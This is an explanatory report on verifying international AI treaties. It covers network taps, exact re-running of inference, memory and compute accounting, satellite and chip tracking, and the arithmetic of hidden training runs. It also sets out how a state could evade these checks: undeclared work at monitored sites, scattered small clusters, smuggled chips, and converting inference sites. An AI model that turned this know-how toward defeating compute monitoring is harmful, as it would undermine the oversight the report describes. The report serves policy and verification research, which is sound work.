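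All this assumes that data can leave only through the tapped cable. Cankaya proposes using cameras and sensors to monitor the cabling, the people entering the building and suspicious radio signals.

The records would be large but manageable. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a unit of 256 Nvidia chips, worth about $10 million, produces 385,000 tokens per second. The usual formatting expands each token to about 250 bytes, so the unit's output comes to 96 MB per second. A year of output would fill about 110 hard drives of 28 terabytes each.

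A company could still run as much inference as it liked under this system, but it would have to declare every model, keep a record of every answer, and let a rival state's computers process a sample of its customers' messages. The ABM Treaty imposed no comparable requirements on operators of ordinary air-defense radars.

### Protecting secrets without a shared chip

The sealed facility would contain model weights and private messages, so the operator would want to be sure that nothing leaked, while the verifier would want to be sure that the results were genuine. A chip that both sides trusted would meet both needs, but it may be impossible to make. Cankaya cites research in which attackers sabotaged a chip by altering its chemical makeup during manufacture, a change that is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades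 trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

In Cankaya's design, each party relies on its own computers, and the parts that both must trust contain no electronics that process information. The most important is an optical splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibers fused together so that light entering one comes out of both. Either side can examine it under a microscope.

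Splitters let each party check what the other's equipment sends. When the verifier's tap sends a hash, the operator gets a copy of the signal, computes the same hash from its own record, and confirms that the tap has sent nothing else. The timing of the signal could still carry a hidden message, so the operator's equipment resends each signal at a different moment. A second splitter lets the verifier check that the hash went through unchanged.

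Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues give a more detailed design for such a tap in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). Their device finds the fields in network traffic that a sender can fill with almost any number and overwrites them with random numbers to which both parties contribute. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

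The sealed facility would hold at least three computers from different suppliers, one trusted by each party and one by a third party. A result would leave only if all of the computers produced the same one. Re-running a large model also takes fast AI chips, which the verifier may not trust. A small device that the verifier does trust would therefore give the fast chip the inputs but not the operator's claimed answer, so the chip could match that answer only by doing the calculation.

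Nuclear arms control has precedents for this, such as the duplicate sets of measuring equipment under the treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions. Cankaya also points to CIVET, a system that analyzes radiation from a warhead and gives inspectors only a pass or a fail.

### How many samples are enough

Suppose a share p of the records is bad and the verifier checks n records at random. The chance that every check passes is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one bad record is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

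If all n checks pass, the verifier can ask how large p could be before such a clean result had less than a 5 percent chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n. The verifier can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the bad share is below about 3/n. Cankaya's table of results includes these:

| Checks, all passed | Bad share is below (95% confidence) | Chance of catching a bad share of 0.1% |
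|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 99.995% |

The size of the site doesn't appear in the formula. Three hundred clean checks limit the bad share to about 1 percent whether the site gives a million answers a day or a billion, so even a large site needs few checks. But at a large site, 1 percent can still be many records. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 chips answer 17 billion requests a day. About 170 million of those records could still be bad after 300 clean checks, and about 5 million after 10,000.

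The longer an operator cheats, the more likely it is to be caught. If 0.1 percent of its records are bad and the verifier makes 300 checks a day, the verifier has a 26 percent chance of finding a bad record on the first day and a 95 percent chance within ten days.

The formula assumes that a check always detects a bad record. If a check detects one only half the time, the verifier needs twice as many checks. Records also differ in size, so the verifier should choose each one with probability proportional to the computation it took. Otherwise the result limits only the share of records that are bad, and those records could account for a larger share of the computation.

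Accidental faults are a more awkward problem. If they spoil one record in 10,000, a verifier making 3,000 checks has about a 26 percent chance of finding at least one failure at a site that has done nothing wrong. One failure in 3,000 raises the upper limit on the share of bad records only from 0.10 to about 0.16 percent, but it might still alarm a suspicious government. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence on Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating over ambiguous technical evidence, and wants the parties to agree in advance on how to trace each failure to its cause.

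### Why exact repetition is hard

AI chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. For example, a calculator that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and because it rounds as it adds, the order of addition can change the result. That order depends on the chip type, the software, and the batch size (the number of requests the chip handles together). The differences are usually tiny, but if the verifier has to accept near matches, some of the output will always be open to doubt.

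Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of this apparent randomness is predictable. In experiments with ordinary software on rented Nvidia chips, repeated runs matched to the last bit, even on different chips of the same type, as long as the chip type, software, number format, batch size and division of work among chips stayed the same. The exceptions came from a few programs that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. These programs affected only some models in compressed number formats.

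An operator that wants repeatable work must therefore record those conditions and keep the exact weights. Only the batch size changes during normal inference, and recording it adds one number per step.

Cankaya also wrote software that imitates the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor, so that a verifier wouldn't need the same chips as the operator. In one test, the software ran the part of Qwen3-4B, a small language model with 4 billion parameters, that compares tokens with each other. All 71 million intermediate values matched those from the real chip.

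Recording the batch size may not always be enough. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) includes tests of models that turn text into lists of numbers for searching. Repeated runs matched there too, but in one compressed format the results shifted by up to 0.03 depending on the other inputs in the batch. In Cankaya's experiments, only the number of other requests had mattered. An operator using that format would have to keep the whole batch.

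The sensitivity to batch size can also help the verifier, because an undeclared request processed alongside declared ones will often change how the chip rounds the declared answers. DeepSeek built software for its V4 model that gives the same result at any batch size, reportedly with little loss of speed. This makes answers easier to repeat but removes this sign of undeclared requests.

The evidence does not yet show that the method would work in a frontier data center. Most frontier models use only some of their parameters for each token. Models of this type gave repeatable results in Cankaya's tests, but the imitation software does not yet cover them. It also covers only Nvidia chips. Cankaya expects the method to work on other makes, but for a treaty with China, someone would have to show that it works on Huawei's.

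### Work that leaves no recorded answer

Taps and re-computation account for what leaves a site, but a chip could do undeclared work and keep the result in its memory. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their tap prevents the results of hidden work from leaving the site but doesn't directly prevent the work itself. Re-computation also can't show whether somebody later uses a genuine answer to train a model elsewhere, or what happens on chips outside the declared sites.

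Recording and re-running a site's declared inference makes reinforcement learning harder to pass off as ordinary service. The model being trained changes with each update, so its answers would stop matching the declared model's unless the operator declared every new version.

To look for work that produces no output, the verifier must account for the site's whole capacity. One method is proof of work. The verifier measures how long the sampled requests take on the same type of chip, uses this to estimate the time needed for all the declared requests, and compares the estimate with the chip time available. A site with 1,000 chips has 24,000 chip-hours a day. If the declared requests account for 21,600 of them, 10 percent remains unexplained.

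Measuring time is better than counting FLOP, because chips run so far below their top speed during inference that a FLOP count would make even an honest site look mostly idle. Honest sites also have quiet hours, and the operator would need to show that the chips were idle then, perhaps with power sensors.

Proof of memory applies the same idea to storage space. The verifier sets a very short deadline and asks for random pieces of the data that the operator says is in a server's memory. Cankaya says that reading from a server's own memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds, so a late answer suggests that the data was somewhere else. If the declared data fills the memory, there is no room for anything undeclared. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a verifier can use such timing to tell two servers apart over a data center's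 network.

The verifier could also require periodic memory wipes. The operator fills the memory with random data, the verifier checks samples of it to confirm that nothing else is left, and the operator then reloads the declared model. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*, which reports initial experiments with Nvidia's H200 chips, estimates that a wipe would take about 24 hours on a newer GB200 system because its disks are slow to fill. Wiping everything except the disks would take about 43 minutes for one GB200 compute tray, the part of a rack that holds the chips.

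### How strict the checks would have to be

Clymer (2026), in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, sets three thresholds and argues that meeting any one of them would probably make training impractical with today's algorithms:

- Proof of work or memory accounts for more than 95 percent of computation.
- The operator wipes the memory every few minutes.
- Re-computation leaves less than 0.01 percent of output unexplained.

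The 95 percent figure is based on the assumption that a state might hide about 5 percent of its chips from the verifier anyway. Secret work at declared sites that stayed below that share would add little to what the state could already do elsewhere.

The wipe threshold depends on a limit of 100 KB per second on each rack's traffic. At that speed, a 3 GB model would take just over eight hours to arrive, so frequent wipes would erase it before it was complete. Under a looser interconnect limit, such as the 125 MB per second in Lucid Computing's design, the same file would take 24 seconds. A treaty would therefore have to set the wipe rule and the traffic limit together.

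Some of the post's arithmetic is wrong, but its thresholds still hold. Clymer estimates a rack's normal traffic from Google's total of 480 trillion tokens a month on roughly 3 million H100-equivalents. For a rack of 100, that comes to about 6,000 tokens per second, not the 12 billion in the post, but the resulting estimate of 20 KB per second is about right. A 10 GB file would take about four months to send at 1 KB per second, not six.

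No published result yet meets any of the thresholds at a frontier site. The 5.9 percent limit from the power experiments comes close to Clymer's 5 percent, but only with further restrictions on the operator. A 43-minute wipe can't be run every few minutes, and even one every eight hours would take about 9 percent of a rack's time.

Re-computation looks more promising. If every check requires an exact match, the verifier needs about 30,000 clean checks, a manageable number, to show with 95 percent confidence that less than 0.01 percent of the records are bad. Existing prototypes accept near matches instead, and Clymer puts the unexplained share in them at about 1 percent.

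Clymer originally concluded that nobody had shown whether governments could introduce such checks quickly. Clymer later edited the post after more thought and conversations with others, and now considers it feasible to develop the checks at short notice. Clymer expects prototypes of some within months and thinks proof of memory and re-computation are the most likely to work.

Even then, the protection might not last. Clymer guesses that developers would need at least a year to adapt their training methods to any of these checks, but does not extend that guess to a period when AI is rapidly inventing new algorithms.

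### Cost and readiness

The parts are cheap compared with the data centers they would monitor:

| Measure | Estimated cost | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|
| Taps on a site's links to the outside | Under 0.01% of the data center's cost | Stock exchanges use similar devices |
| Taps on the storage network | About 0.3 to 0.5% | Engineers still have to test whether splitting the light leaves a strong enough signal |
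| Taps on the network between chips | About 0.2 to 1.5% | Probably limited to random samples of traffic |
| Re-running samples | Tens to hundreds of ordinary processors | Exact on Nvidia chips for one small model |
| Memory wipes | 43 minutes to 24 hours of lost work each time | Initial experiments |

Cankaya estimates that the equipment to record the outside links of a site with 200,000 chips would cost about $885,000, even allowing for a hundred times the expected traffic. Colossus 1, an xAI data center built from similar units, cost $9.3 billion. The German stock exchange already uses 60 such recording devices in Frankfurt for its network traffic.

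These prices are mostly for hardware. Guards, shielding, inspectors and the sealed facilities would be extra, and might well cost more than the taps. Cankaya's target is for the whole system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent.

Zero-knowledge proofs might one day replace the sealed facility. They let an operator prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. In tests Cankaya cites, one Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, about 280 chips could produce 30,000 proofs in a day, a small share of a fleet of 200,000. Cankaya estimates that a model a hundred times larger would need ten times as many chips. However, the proofs use whole-number arithmetic and don't yet reproduce the rounding of AI chips, so they can't confirm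 an exact match.

Developers may have their own reasons to pay for some of this work, such as protecting models from tampering by insiders. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that signs a model's outputs to show which weights produced them.

Fewer people have tried to break these systems. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project in which one team builds verification equipment and another attacks it. It cites an assessment by Amodo Design that ranks such testing among the least developed parts of the field. This gap is serious because a state could practice privately on a copy of the equipment before trying anything at a monitored site.

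### Verifying training itself

A verifier might also want to check training at the declared training sites, for example to confirm that a run stayed below an agreed size. This is harder than checking inference because a training run can spread across a whole data center. A group of a few hundred chips can answer inference requests on its own, so taps around the group capture all the relevant traffic. For training, the taps have to surround the entire cluster or sample the very fast traffic inside it. Baker and colleagues think tapping the connections of individual chips would be very difficult.

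Training is also harder to repeat exactly than inference, because training software more often adds numbers in the order they arrive, which can vary between runs. Predictable alternatives exist, and Cankaya says frontier developers already prefer them because they make training more stable, though Cankaya tested only inference.

Each check would also take more computation. Suppose the example model with 100 billion active parameters trains on 10 million tokens per step. Repeating one step takes 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 30,000 times as much as repeating a 1,000-token answer. The run has 2 million steps, and the operator can't keep a copy of the weights after each one, so the sealed facility would have to start from the last copy saved before the step the verifier picked and repeat every step up to that one.

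A treaty modeled on missile test ranges could omit most of this, because it would allow training at the declared sites. The verifier could count chips and test finished models at those sites, and use re-computation only at the inference sites, where it works best.

### Guarantees built into the chip

In the longer term, chips could report on their own work, as in Aarne and Petrie's design with a second processor beside the AI chip. These reports would cover work that never leaves the chip, which taps can't record. Some AI chips already have a simpler feature, which *AViD Workshop 2026* describes as a way to prove that nobody has tampered with the code running on them.

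Between rival states, such a proof is only as trustworthy as the company that made the chip. Cankaya doubts that governments would trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, or even their own. If American data centers used Nvidia's chips, China would be relying on an American company to vouch for American compliance.

New chips also take years to design and manufacture, but Cankaya wants a system that states could install in weeks or months. Clymer suggests that governments could use taps and re-computation at first, and might have sturdier on-chip features after about two years of work. Until operators had replaced their older chips, the verifier would need both systems.

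## Hidden training sites and the conversion of inference sites

Network taps, power sensors and re-computation cover only the data centers where a verifier has set them up. A state could avoid them by training at a site it never declared. It could also obey the agreement until it was ready to leave, then convert its inference sites to training.

A state that is allowed to train openly at declared sites has less reason to hide a training run than a state under a complete ban. It would want a hidden site mainly to exceed a ceiling on training capacity, skip safety tests or keep part of its program out of a rival's reach. Stricter rules at the declared sites would therefore make a hidden site more valuable.

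### Searching for buildings

Satellites are good at finding large data centers. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a test in which Clymer's image classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Four misses are too few to establish an exact lower limit on detectable size, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers.

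Small sites are harder to find mainly because their cooling equipment looks ordinary. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off 10 megawatts of heat but fits into about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. Smaller sites don't need towers:

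| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Where similar equipment is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Outdoor air-conditioning units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

Epoch AI looks for backup generators and substations, and uses images of cleared land and new roofs to date a site's construction. When images alone don't reveal a site, its researchers search for documents such as building permits. A secret project is unlikely to publish those, so the method would probably find fewer sites in a hostile country than its success with commercial data centers suggests.

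In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising because chips give off heat that is hard to mask. But they accept that a state could put a data center underground or disguise its cooling.

Power records have similar limits. Cryptocurrency mines draw the same kind of steady load as data centers, and the US government has identified 137 of them with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates that a site with 5,000 H100 chips needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and describes this as too little to reveal the site. A verifier would also need the other country's utility records, which it could get only through cooperation or spying.

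All this becomes less reliable if a state is actively hiding something. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody can then rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

### Counting chips instead

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends focusing on chips. A state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, but it would have to get them first, and fewer than 20 factories make AI chips. Further up the supply chain, only three companies make high-bandwidth memory and only one, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines.

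A search for data centers would also find many sites that have nothing to do with AI. In 2024, more than 80 percent of the electricity used by data centers went to work other than AI, and some non-AI sites run secret government networks that no state would want to open to inspection. The report still favors watching construction as well, since each method may find sites that the other misses.

Chip records are far from complete. *How to Catch a GPU* uses Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owned them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Even with better tracing, about a million chips might remain unaccounted for. If each is roughly equal to an H100, together they would nearly match Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center.

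Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, either. Epoch AI has identified the sites that house just 15 percent of the 20.2 million, though it looked only for large sites.

Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. According to Epoch AI, American prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips to a middleman who was sending them on to China. Epoch AI also found that, in trade records for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. MIRI's figure of $500,000 for 16 H100s implies a price of about $31,000 per chip, so the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 100,000 of them. Epoch AI published the comparison in September 2026, so customs records may reveal a flow of chips only after they have been installed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute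 Does China Have?* treats the national total as an open question and approaches it from both supply and demand.

Objects much larger than chips have been hard to count from outside. The Soviet Union had to dismantle older submarine missile launchers in exchange for new ones above a total of 740. According to testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1979, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to report an excess of six in 1975. The Soviet Union reported 23, and the Americans then confirmed that number. A truthful declaration can be more accurate than a rival's estimate, but inspectors can confirm only the chips they are shown.

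If the verifier tracked every new chip from the factory to a known site, it would only have to search for chips made before the agreement began, and those would gradually fail or become outdated. But inference chips can also train models, so the tracking would have to include chips at inference sites. A treaty could let companies run as much inference as they liked, but they would still have to disclose how many chips they had and where.

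### What insiders could reveal

People who build, supply or work at a hidden site may report it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs simpler and closer to ready than most technical checks. But they say it is unclear how well these programs would work, because that depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal those people are.

Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their information leads to. Merrill Lynch agreed to a $415 million settlement in 2016 over its misuse of customer funds, and the three people who had exposed it later received $83 million. But a determined government could stop its employees from contacting a foreign inspectorate, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds anonymous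 channels, and sting operations to catch researchers willing to join a secret project.

Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to come forward because states would probably sign an agreement like theirs only if many people were worried about AI. That is reasonable for a ban meant to prevent extinction, but people might take fewer risks to report a breach of a treaty that allowed the same training at a declared site.

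Inspections are better for checking a suspected site than for finding a hidden one. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China could inspect sites at random or on suspicion. Random visits would rarely find one hidden building in a large country, so inspectors would usually need a satellite image, a shipping record or an informant to know where to look.

The record in nuclear arms control gives some reason for optimism about combining such methods. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that the strongest systems for checking arsenals, nuclear programs and weapon tests had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. The weaker systems that preceded them did miss major violations. This record can't include violations that nobody discovered. The first verification system for AI would also probably resemble the weaker systems more closely.

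### Two worked examples

The importance of hidden chips depends on how quickly they could finish a training run. A run's duration is its total FLOP divided by the product of the number of chips, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it achieves. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in a 16-bit format common in training. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

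Suppose that someone tries to repeat this run on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, at 50 percent of their top speed:

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

5 × 10²⁶ / (8 × 10¹⁵) = 6.25 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 2,000 years

A lower-precision format could halve the time. The calculation assumes that no chip fails and that the model fits in the cluster's memory, both of which favor the cheater.

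Now suppose that a state with five million H100-equivalents hides 5 percent of them, or 250,000, and uses them at 40 percent of their top speed:

250,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 10²⁰ FLOP per second

5 × 10²⁶ / 10²⁰ = 5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 58 days

This assumes that the chips can work together without losing much speed. Hiding 5 percent does not seem very difficult, given that Epoch AI could not trace 22 percent of the world's chips to a particular company.

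Both examples need updating. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the trend continued, the largest runs would have reached roughly 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. But a state may not need a run that large. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

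National chip stocks are less certain. If each of the 1.12 million chips attributed to China equals one H100, 5 percent of China's stock is 56,000 H100-equivalents. That figure may be too high because Huawei's chips are slower, or too low because of smuggling. The sources give no comparable total for the United States, so the table assumes 15 million H100-equivalents, of which 5 percent is 750,000. In the table, the 16-chip cluster runs at 50 percent of its top speed and the other clusters run at 40 percent.

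| Hidden chips | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40 years | 400 years | 2,000 years | 20,000 years |
| 56,000 (5% of China's estimated stock) | 5 days | 52 days | 8 months | 7 years |
| 250,000 (5% of five million) | 28 hours | 12 days | 58 days | 19 months |
| 750,000 (5% of an assumed US stock) | 9 hours | 4 days | 19 days | 6 months |

A small unmonitored cluster is therefore harmless for now, but a country that hid even a small share of its national chip stock could do harm. With 56,000 hidden chips, China could not keep up with the largest training runs, but it could exceed a treaty threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP within a week. Those chips would draw about 56 megawatts. Satellite images would probably reveal them in one building, but they would be much harder to find if they were spread across 56 buildings drawing one megawatt each.

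Developing a new model also takes computing beyond the final training run. Transformer quotes a researcher named You, who says that AI companies use a lot of compute on experiments to find the best training methods. A secret project under a complete ban would have to run many of those experiments itself. But if a treaty allowed training at declared sites, a state could develop its methods there legally and use a hidden site only for the final run.

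### Better algorithms and scattered sites

The times in the table shrink as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. At that rate, 16 H100s could match Grok 4 in about eight years if the run started five years from now, and in less than one year if it started seven years from now.

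The parties could lower the treaty's threshold at the same pace, but one that started at 10²⁵ FLOP would drop to about 4 × 10²² in five years. Sixteen H100s could perform that many operations in two months, so the treaty would then have to cover clusters that a university department or a small company might own.

Each year, chips also do about 1.6 times as much work for the same electricity. Together with better algorithms, this would cut the power needed to train a given model in a given time almost fivefold a year. In two years, a run that takes a 10-megawatt site today would need about 0.4 megawatts if the hidden site could get new chips, or about 1.1 megawatts if tracking kept it to its old ones.

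*How to Catch a GPU* therefore predicts that the search for hidden sites will fail before other parts of verification. Smaller sites are harder to see, whereas tracking can follow each chip no matter how many chips a violation requires. Small numbers of chips would still be easier to steal, and a state might eventually build a secret chip factory.

Spreading training across many sites would make the search harder still. Google has already trained Gemini models across several data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centers, and argues that even a 30 percent higher cost would not deter a state that had decided to cheat.

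MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines a more extreme case, in which a cheater spreads a run over many clusters, each too small to require registration. The analysis exposed a gap in MIRI's draft treaty, which limited a cluster's computing speed but not its memory. MIRI has since added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. It estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of such a run and requires five times as many clusters. The exact numbers are uncertain because they come from a simulator that extrapolates from smaller published experiments.

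Scattering the chips makes each site less visible but involves more people. MIRI estimates that a secret frontier run would now need tens of thousands of clusters, and technicians would have to set up and maintain every one. If each cluster had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of exposure, the chance of at least one being exposed would be about 2 percent for 20 clusters and more than 99.99 percent for 10,000. Real risks would not be equal or independent, but a few dozen medium-sized sites would probably be easier to hide than one huge site or thousands of tiny ones.

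Finding one small site might not prove much, because its operator could say it worked alone. Inspectors would have to connect it to the others. A treaty that allowed inference everywhere would make this harder, since clusters of AI chips with internet connections would be common.

### How quickly an inference site could change sides

A country planning to break out of a treaty doesn't need to hide anything until the last moment. Under the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union had long warning of a breakout because large radars took years to build. In 1988 the American organization in charge of missile defense research estimated that, even if the treaty ended at once, the Soviet Union could not finish a nationwide system with thousands of interceptors before 2000.

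At an inference site, the chips, power and cooling are already in place. How long a conversion would take depends on what the treaty had done to the network:

- If the site kept a network suitable for training, the operator would only have to load different software, which might take hours.
- If a device slowed the traffic between groups of chips, the operator would have to bypass it and test the faster connections. This might take days.
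- If the operator had removed the fast cables and switches, it would have to obtain and install new ones, which might take weeks or months.

These are rough guesses, because no published test has measured a conversion. Finke's figure of about four months for the fastest construction of an entire frontier data center suggests an upper limit on conversion time for a state that had the parts ready. Some projects take longer. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that Meta's Prometheus site began as a conventional data center and turned to frontier AI in early 2025. Its power was due to grow from 319 to more than 1,360 megawatts by late 2026. But most of that time presumably went into adding capacity, which an existing AI site would not have to do.

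Under the SALT rules for dismantling launchers, restoring a launcher had to take at least as long as building a new one. Graybeal recalled that the United States obtained about 80 percent of the detailed requirements it proposed. The launcher rule suggests that restoring a training network should take at least four months. A device that an operator can bypass in a day would not meet that standard, while chips built into small groups with no fast outside connections would come closer.

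Once converted, a large site could finish a run quickly. Under a ceiling of 100,000 H100-equivalents, Colossus 2 would have about a million left for inference. At 40 percent of their top speed, these could perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in two weeks, and a run ten times as large would take five months. Both are much shorter than the three years the Standing Consultative Commission needed to settle the status of the Kamchatka radar.

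The work of converting an inference site for training would happen indoors, and the building might look the same from outside. The other parties would get a warning only if they had cameras, sensors or inspectors inside, so sites where states are free to run inference would still have to be monitored.

### From one success to wide use

A successful missile defense test gave a country knowledge, but the country still had to build interceptors, silos and radars before it had a defense. The Soviet Union, for example, spent about 12 years modernizing its one site around Moscow, which had at most 100 interceptors. Other countries could usually see the flight tests, so they had some warning before deployment began.

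A trained model can go into use much faster. The weights of DeepSeek-R1 take up 1.34 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so copying them over an ordinary data center link of 10 gigabits per second would take about 18 minutes. Engineers would need more time to test the model and adapt their software, but a state with idle or interruptible inference capacity could have it running at many sites within days.

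This weakens a treaty that restricts only training. A cheater would have to hide only one training run, and could then use the resulting model on chips that the treaty allowed it to own. The ABM Treaty did not have an equivalent weakness, because neither country had thousands of legal, empty launchers ready for a new interceptor.

Some checks at inference sites could make it harder to use a model trained at a hidden site. Re-running sampled answers would reveal an undeclared model, and an interconnect limit would slow the arrival of new weights. If verifiers had to approve any transfer faster than the limit, they could ask where a new model came from, but every new commercial model would then need their approval too.

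### Whether cheating would pay

Verification can be useful without catching every violation. Graybeal argued in 1979 that the risk of getting caught is always greater than zero and that cheating has drawbacks even if it succeeds. A secret weapons program would probably take longer, cost more and produce a less reliable system. Soviet leaders would have to weigh these drawbacks, and the political damage if they were caught, against the military gain. Graybeal did not believe they would sign an agreement if they could reach their military goals only by cheating on it.

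Much of this applies to AI. A hidden run would need chips that a state could otherwise use openly, and spreading them out would make the training slower and more expensive. But unlike an interceptor, a model can be tested thoroughly inside the building where it was trained. The risk of poor reliability would therefore deter a state less than it deterred the Soviet Union.

Suppose a state gains G from cheating, suffers a political loss L if caught, and has a probability p of being caught. If detection comes in time to stop the run, the state gains on average from cheating only if (1 − p)G is greater than pL. A detection chance above 50 percent is therefore enough to deter cheating when the loss equals the gain, and a chance above 25 percent is enough when the loss is three times the gain. Any extra cost of hiding the run lowers these thresholds.

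If the verifier detects the run only after it has finished, however, the state keeps the model. The state then gains from cheating whenever G is greater than pL, the chance of detection multiplied by the loss. If the loss equals the gain, only certain detection would remove the incentive to cheat. If the loss is three times the gain, the chance of detection would have to be above 33 percent. In the example with 250,000 hidden chips, the verifier would have 58 days to find the site, prove its case and persuade other governments to act.

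The gain from one hidden training run could also be larger than anything the Soviet Union could have expected from one illegal test. The Soviet Union would have needed years of illegal air-defense tests to get a working defense, while one hidden run might produce a complete model. Even a high risk of detection might not stop a government that believed the model would give it a decisive advantage.

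Graybeal also thought that Soviet uncertainty about American monitoring was one of the best deterrents to cheating, and he wanted to preserve it by keeping the details secret. Secrecy would be harder to maintain with taps and sensors that both parties have to inspect before they trust them. Intelligence agencies could still keep a possible cheater uncertain about satellites, informants and intercepted messages.

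How much risk to accept is ultimately a political choice. War on the Rocks draws this lesson from the nuclear test ban talks of the early 1960s, when each side proposed a number of inspections based on how much uncertainty its government would tolerate, not on seismologists' calculations. The two sides could not agree on a number, and the treaty they signed in 1963 left out underground tests, which would have required the most intrusive checks.
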